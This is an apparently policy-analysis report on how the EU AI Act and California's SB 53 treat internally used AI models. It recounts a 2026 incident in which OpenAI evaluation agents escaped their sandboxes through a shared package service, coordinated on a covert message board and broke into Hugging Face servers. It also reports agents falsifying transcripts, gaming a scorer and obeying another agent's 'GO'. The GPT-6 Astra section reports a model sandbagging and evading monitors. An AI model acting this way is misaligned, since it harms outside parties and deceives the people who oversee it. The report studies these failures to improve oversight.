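The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on a provider that places a model on the Union market. Article 3 defines this as making the model available there for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. AI systems, which combine models with other software so that people can use them, can also come under the Act when a provider puts them into service. The Act has no equivalent rule for a model on its own.

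On a plain reading, a model that never leaves the company is never placed on the market, so Article 55's duties to assess risks and secure the model do not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties begin once the model is on the market, and they do not apply to a provider's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

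Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats the question as open and describes two ways the Act might cover internal models. One depends on a broad reading of "supply", under which a company supplies a model to the market when its own European staff use it for business. The European Commission's guidelines lend this reading some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But few people would say that a tool a company keeps for itself is on the market. Pistillo acknowledges this and adds that the reading would nearly erase the distinction between placing on the market and putting into service.

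He finds another argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, files and computing power to do useful research, so it is normally part of a system by the time engineers rely on it. On this view, the duties could begin on the first day of serious internal use, months before any launch.

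The recital's exception for purely internal processes is the main obstacle. The outcome may depend on what counts as "essential" to a product. If a model only drafts meeting minutes, the exception plainly applies. If it wrote most of the code in a product that European customers use, a regulator could argue that the product depended on it, and that argument gets stronger as models do more of the work. The company could reply that engineers might have written the same code themselves. Neither side can rely heavily on the recital, because it can only help interpret the Act's articles.

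Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim that a model which automates AI research qualifies. The Act seems to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo draws on a similar distinction in European chemicals law. There, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault would be scientific, and using an AI system to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because scientific research can be very large in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider,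 and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

The word "solely" probably matters more than the definition of science. A model that a company intends to sell, or also uses in its ordinary business, is not solely for research. The exclusion would be more useful to a laboratory that planned to keep its models for research permanently.

Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This covers much of the work of building a model, such as training runs and early tests. It is less helpful for a finished system that the company already uses in its daily work, if that use counts as putting the system into service.

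Even under a generous interpretation, whether the law covers internal use could depend on where the model is used. If only employees in San Francisco use it, it is hard to see how the company has supplied it on the Union market. The argument that it has is stronger if engineers in a European office use it too.

Pistillo argues that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act might then cover a modest internal system but exempt the most capable models. METR reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, so the anomaly is real. But an odd result doesn't prove that legislators intended something else, and they deliberately limited the duties for general-purpose models to those on the market. Until the Commission or a court decides, the safer prediction is that these duties don't cover a model that a company never releases.

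The voluntary Code of Practice goes further than the Act's text. Companies that sign it must count the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. They must also tell the Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This could reveal a good deal about a model's internal history once the company brings it to market. But the Code probably cannot create a duty for a model that the Act does not cover.

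### A standard for internal-use reports

The state laws leave companies to decide what an internal-use report contains. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose risk reports that would give companies a common standard that also suits the European Code. Under their proposal, a system would need a report if it is riskier than anything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its aims harder to check. Adding a single tool or fixing a bug would not require a report.

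The report would contain a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the company's use of the system is acceptably safe. When a new model or a serious incident undermines the old argument, the company would have 14 days to provide a new one. It would also report every three months to capture the cumulative effect of many small changes. Under this standard, OpenAI would probably have had to rewrite its safety case after the long-horizon model escaped from its sandbox.

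The argument would cover the means, motive and opportunity of misbehaving models as well as malicious employees. The long-horizon model's means would include its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Evidence about motive could come from records of earlier misconduct and from "honeypot" tests, in which evaluators give a model an apparently unwatched chance to break the rules. Opportunity would depend on the model's permissions, its network access and how quickly a monitor could stop it.

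Each kind of argument has a different weakness. A company can say that its model lacks the skill to do harm, but this becomes less true with each new generation of models. It can point to its controls, but these are reassuring only if testers keep trying to defeat them. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, although motive is the hardest to measure because models sometimes behave well only while someone is testing them. They want evidence on all three, so that the whole case does not fail if one argument turns out to be wrong.

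A 14-day reporting deadline is less satisfactory, because a model may have been working for two weeks before a regulator hears of it. Stix and colleagues want companies to evaluate models for scheming, and put suitable controls in place, before internal use begins. That rule is better for a model with access to training code, which could alter a successor in far less than 14 days. The company could still send the regulator a written report later.

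Another difficulty is that the safety case need only show that internal use adds little risk compared with models and tools already available to the public. This standard avoids blaming a company for dangers that exist anyway, but it also lets each company accept more internal risk as public models become more dangerous. An absolute limit on the most serious risks would prevent this, though there is no agreed way to calculate one.

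### Secrecy, burden and outside visibility

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. Competitors could infer that a launch is coming just from learning that a new internal model exists. If a company revealed that it had moved half its computing power to automated research, others might feel forced to do the same, so disclosure meant to improve safety could intensify the race. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help attackers, or help a model that came across them avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing brief summaries, delaying sensitive facts, and giving the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

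Those measures don't remove the risk to a company's reputation. If a summary showed that a model often worked for days without supervision, the company might face hostile questions even if nothing had gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding bad practices early. They do, but a company can get that benefit without telling anyone what it finds, so it will probably disclose less than the public would want unless a law requires more.

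Reporting is a burden, but a manageable one. Evaluations of long research tasks need expensive computing and careful setup, and internal models change too often for a company to repeat every test on every version. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The IAPS proposal lets a company reuse recent results and largely repeat its previous report if little has changed. The cost of a few specialists is a weak objection to reporting, since the state laws require internal-use summaries only from large developers.

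There is also some direct evidence that outsiders find problems a company has missed. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a single exercise at a company that had agreed to it, and other developers' systems may be better or worse. A written report would probably not have exposed the same weaknesses, because Anthropic could not have described flaws it didn't know about. Confidential reports are more useful if somebody outside the company can test their claims. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 might do this.

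The public needs much less detail than a regulator. A company could say whether it uses a model more capable than any it sells, what kinds of work the model does, how long it runs unattended, and what share of changes to training software a person reviews. This would do little to help a thief and would reveal less about strategy than many product announcements do. It would also let outsiders see whether human review was declining as models took on more work. SB 53 does not require a company to publish any of these facts about a model it never releases.

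## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The frontier AI laws require developers to tell officials about certain serious events, usually within days. The reporting requirement in California's law, SB 53, had its first major test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing models and datasets. State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

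### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents could all install software through one package service inside the company, and they got out of their sandboxes through it.

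According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble started in May, when agents in training runs discovered that they could leave one another notes on the package service. By May 26, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the service down. After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the gaps it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

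By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages. Between July 10 and 13, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, along with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. An unreleased research model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

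Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. Staff investigating the breach wanted to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. Those models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data, so the staff used an open-weight model.

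OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, only to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and on July 20 the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face learned the source of the intrusion from OpenAI that day, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI told the public on July 21, calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

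### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but continued anyway, while a few refused.

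OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

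Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the other evidence but is only partly reassuring, because agents with no apparent wish to harm anyone still broke into another company for a test score.

### Causes in the model and in the company

The models were very persistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent that had stopped and reported an impossible task would have had no reason to look for a way out. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to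 the research model, and that training had rewarded these attempts.

The agents were also too ready to take direction from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code.

OpenAI is responsible for these tendencies in the sense that it trained the models. But they are properties of the weights, so any other developer with the same weights would have to deal with them. Other causes depended on how OpenAI ran its tests.

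Isolation was weak because agents that should have been separate shared a package service and a set of credentials. OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations, although it already used them to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

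The decision to reduce the safeguards is harder to judge. In a later test by OpenAI, the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But a developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on will not learn what someone who stole the weights could do with them. Reducing the safeguards would have been defensible if OpenAI had compensated with stronger isolation and closer monitoring, but it did not.

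OpenAI also responded too slowly. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The message board is the clearest example. One team had seen an agent using it in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know it existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, repaired the software and let the tests resume two days later.

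Another developer running the same benchmark with the same two models would probably have avoided the July breach if it had stopped the run after the June 27 alert until it understood what the agents were doing. The risk was therefore company-level, although a company with weak models could have been just as careless without any of its agents reaching Hugging Face.

The evidence about the company is less independent than the evidence about the agents. OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events between June 26 and July 13, and their review did not cover its own investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers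 from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. For now, the public explanation of why staff let the tests continue comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Brookings notes that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the office's yearly summaries of them begin in 2027.

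The Act covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the July breach. Even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most valuable weights to a public website, this clause would not have required a report unless someone was later injured.

Loss of control of a frontier model is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. In ordinary language, OpenAI lost control of its agents. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, declined to give legislators a legal classification in August because its investigation was unfinished. The classification did not affect the duty to report, since no one was injured.

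A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, but no published account suggests losses near that amount.

The remaining clause applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require any injury, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

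OpenAI has a reasonable argument that this clause doesn't apply either. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is not obviously a safety control. They acted during an evaluation, and stealing some code and data is far less serious than killing 50 people.

But the agents also learned to falsify transcripts of their own actions, making them show one command when the agents had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Developers read such transcripts to find out what their agents have done, so falsifying them undermines monitoring even if the agents meant them for the scorer. The exception for evaluations is also narrow. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on specified software and neither asked for nor expected false records.

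Whether the incident meets the clause's catastrophic-risk requirement is a closer question. The clause requires only conduct that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, not a near-catastrophe. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. But a court might want evidence that the falsified records themselves made a catastrophe more likely, and they were a small part of what happened. The breach was arguably reportable under this clause, but a reasonable official could conclude otherwise.

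### The state's explanation

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also said the state knew of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not through required reports.

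It is unclear which threshold Snow meant. Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that no company met the Act's thresholds when it passed, which sounds like a remark about training compute. If he was agreeing with her, the state's position would be that OpenAI's models were too small for the Act to cover. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI describes the research model's scale only as comparable to that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

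He more likely meant the threshold of harm. Snow told the same hearing that his office had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations, which would make little sense if the office thought those developers had none. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That explanation also concerns the type of incident, not the size of the model.

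On that reading, the state was right about the three clauses that require injury or catastrophic harm. Neither of its public explanations addresses deception. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about falsified transcripts 16 days after Snow spoke, and those findings gave officials a good reason to reconsider.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. He could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke promises in its safety framework about internal testing or incident response, even if the company had no duty to report the breach.

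### The same breach under the other laws

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's text mostly supports him. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways. These included a covered model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July breach fits both descriptions, neither of which requires an injury.

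OpenAI could still have argued that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it, but that argument is weak because the agents shared working credentials and attack methods with each other, which made further attacks easier. The models would also have had to exceed SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds.

The New York and Illinois Acts share SB 53's definitions, so they would probably give the same uncertain result. Their shorter deadline matters only if a company has a reportable incident.

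The European duty to report serious incidents was in force in July, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. The AI Act defines these incidents by their results, including death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of some code and data would be hard to fit into that list. The research model was also never on the European market, so the argument that the breach had to be reported would depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

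The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, goes further by calling on signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model, within five days. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, so if the Code applied, a report to the Commission's AI Office would have been due by July 25.

| Law | In force during the breach? | Deadline for a report | Did the breach qualify? |
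|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | No, Newsom vetoed it | 72 hours | Probably, if the models met its thresholds |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | Arguably, but only as deception |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines | Without undue delay | Doubtful |

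### When a report would have helped

An SB 53 report on the July breach itself would have added little. OpenAI discovered its role on July 20, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public.

Reports on the earlier warnings would have been more useful. If the law had covered agents that escape their isolation, and the deadline had run from when the team noticed the problem in late May, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, the alert of June 27 would have led to a report by June 30. Officials might not have understood the report or been able to stop the test. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and send it to the state under the company's name. That might have put the people who knew about the message board in touch with those who decided to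 restart the evaluations.

An early warning could also have helped other developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had connected test environments to the internet by mistake and that its models believed they were still in an exercise. The models used very basic techniques. The company's configuration was much more to blame than in OpenAI's breach, and the models' efforts to get out were less to blame. Meta disclosed a breakout at about the same time. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

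### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the Act. This was a considerable shift, since OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047.

OpenAI wants the Act to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

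The proposal addresses one of the main failures in July, which was that monitors were not running on the evaluation. OpenAI would have to change little, because it now requires such monitoring for tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A legal duty would still be useful, because it would stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the practice and would bind its competitors. But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an attack on another company, stop it and still have no clear duty to tell the state.

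A federal rule could also change what developers must report. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he would prefer federal regulation. Under SB 53, if the Office of Emergency Services designates a suitable federal standard, a developer can choose to follow it instead of the state's reporting rules. Failing to meet that standard would still violate SB 53, according to California Legislature materials.

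### The cost of a lower threshold

A lower threshold would produce more reports, and many could be trivial. Models often try shortcuts in tests, such as searching online for an answer they are supposed to work out. If developers had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, a small state office could receive thousands of reports of failed cheating and miss the one that mattered. Engineers would also spend time on paperwork instead of fixing the problem.

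The number of reports depends heavily on which incidents the law covers. Anthropic's review found three intrusions in 141,000 logs, or about one in 47,000. A rule covering only unauthorized access to an outsider's systems would have required three reports from that review, which is a small burden. Even a broader rule might be manageable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. There are certainly others that nobody has made public, but an agency with a few qualified staff could handle dozens of reports a year.

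Legislators could also separate urgent reports from routine ones. A developer might have 72 hours to report that a model had entered another organization's systems or taken administrator control of the developer's own, and could list failed attempts in a periodic summary. This rule would have required an urgent report of the events of June 26, even though no outsider had yet been harmed. METR similarly recommends that companies track all incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

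A more serious objection is that a duty to report gives companies a reason to look less carefully. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old logs. If each discovery had exposed it to penalties and bad press, its managers might have preferred not to search. Confidential reporting reduces this problem, and punishing a failure to report more heavily than the incident itself would also reduce it. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help too, because companies could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not monitoring their models.

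Confidentiality also limits the usefulness of incident reports. SB 53 lets officials share them within government, but it does not set up a way to warn other developers or likely victims. If California officials had learned in June that agents were escaping through a common type of software service, the most useful response would have been to tell every company that used one. A lower reporting threshold would achieve much less if officials could not issue such warnings.

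Some of these incidents do raise a problem with the law's training-compute threshold. Guru told legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and she suggested reconsidering the threshold. Requiring covered companies to report intrusions by any of their models would solve this without lowering the threshold for everyone.

For the Hugging Face breach, however, the definition of harm matters more than the compute trigger. SB 1047 and SB 53 share a compute threshold, but SB 1047 would probably have required a report because it covered incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, while most of SB 53's clauses require that someone has already been hurt. If California replaced its compute trigger with one based on research spending but kept SB 53's four kinds of incident, OpenAI could still argue that it had nothing to report.

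## Research direction

A company's research direction is its choice of which capabilities and training methods to pursue, how fast to pursue them, and how much to spend on safety. Suppose two developers have identical models. One plans to build its next generation with a cheaper design that hides part of the model's reasoning, while the other will pay more to keep the reasoning readable. An evaluator who tested both models today would find no difference, although one company is about to make all its later models harder to supervise.

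A company can retrain or withdraw a dangerous model, but its choice of method is harder to reverse because it builds later models on that method and competitors may copy it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues more generally that the size of AI's risks is not fixed. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well staff can inspect its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. This view suits a company that presents itself as the careful builder, but the examples below mostly support it.

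### Methods that make reasoning harder to read

Frontier models usually write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Staff and automated monitors read it for signs of misconduct. A model's monitorability is how reliably these staff and monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from its reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking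 text.

The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But a developer relies partly on monitoring to know whether such results are genuine, so if monitoring becomes less reliable, the evidence for a model's safety can weaken even as its results improve.

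One precaution is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result and then fakes it. A grader that reads the admission can give a low score, but the model can avoid this either by not cheating or by cheating without saying so, so training could teach it to conceal its intentions. If only a separate monitor reads the reasoning, and its findings don't affect the score, the model gains nothing by leaving the admission out. OpenAI recommends this separation in guidelines summarized in the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

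Companies have not always kept the chain of thought hidden from graders during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how graders had access to it in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, in some cases in about 8 percent of training episodes. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitorability.

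A model's architecture can also reduce how much of its reasoning people can read. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth". An ordinary reasoning model writes text after each pass through its layers and then reads that text back. With recurrent depth, the model passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so some of its reasoning never appears as text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, which gives every developer a commercial reason to adopt them.

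Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and OpenAI has not said that the design is why Astra is harder to monitor. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, another former employee, said that if the first press report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That red line is an informal norm and isn't in any of the five laws.

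### How faster research shortens the time for checks

A company also chooses how far to automate its own research, and models already do a growing share of it. Faster research can become dangerous when it outpaces checks that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a company needs six weeks to evaluate a new model, investigate odd results and repair what it finds. If it produces a new generation every six months, it can finish long before the next model is complete. If automation cuts the interval to three weeks, it will have built two more generations by the time it finishes checking the first, and a flaw could pass into both before anyone noticed it.

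Automation may shorten the checks too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defense against other models. That would speed up tests that can run in parallel, but it would help less with outside review or with faults that appear only after weeks of use. Staff would also be relying on models they had not finished checking.

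Amodei wants a law to slow this cycle. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Even if training took no time, a company could complete only about four to six such cycles a year.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which would allow up to 26 cycles. Its staff may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. This is a weakness because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building the next model.

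### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised share and had repeatedly refused requests for chips. One source said leaders had never explained whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or small amounts at first and most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI has not published figures that would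 settle the matter. Disbanding the team greatly weakened any argument that OpenAI still had three years to meet the pledge.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 units three years later, it owes 20 units in total, or 2 percent of what it has by then.

Later figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Anthropic reports staff numbers instead. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. Neither figure shows what share of all research goes to safety.

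A law that required a fixed share would encourage companies to relabel ordinary work. Training a model to be honest about unfinished tasks, for example, reduces risk and improves the product. A duty to disclose spending in standard categories would be easier to defend, although officials would still have to decide which category such work belongs in.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and says it restarted that run on August 28.

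The Wall Street Journal reported that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

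No statute required any of these decisions. SB 53 would require a developer to pause if its published framework promised a pause in those circumstances, but OpenAI described its August measures as part of an approach that goes beyond its existing Preparedness Framework. The companies had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm, and a second breach could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers.

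The pauses are good evidence that leading developers can slow down without a legal order, but weaker evidence that they will do so when it means losing a lead. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule or can check when training starts. The delay itself is probably real, because the company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing commercial products in the meantime, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9.

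### Safety cases before training

On September 28, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases, the structured arguments that Maheshwari and colleagues propose for internal use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries.

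卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team explains how it will discourage misconduct, contain the model and monitor it. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. If a newly found security flaw undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause all training that relied on that case.

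This procedure might have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, because staff would have had to justify continuing after the first escapes. OpenAI has since adopted part of it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

The proposal has limits. The executives with a veto are also responsible for the company's progress, and OpenAI doubts that it can yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities emerge with each generation of models. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. A developer normally settles a model's architecture before pretraining, so by the time a safety case is due, it may already have spent heavily on a design that hides reasoning. A safety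 case for one training run also doesn't address whether the company should be automating its research at all.

### What the laws require

AGORA's text of SB 53 lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must cover, and none of them is the choice of method, the pace of research or spending on safety. The legislature declares in its findings a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but the Act's reporting duties don't require companies to disclose what they are researching.

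The Act's clauses on internal use apply to some results of these choices, such as a model that can circumvent oversight more easily because its reasoning is less readable. A company could promise in its framework to wait 60 days before using such a model extensively, but it doesn't have to.

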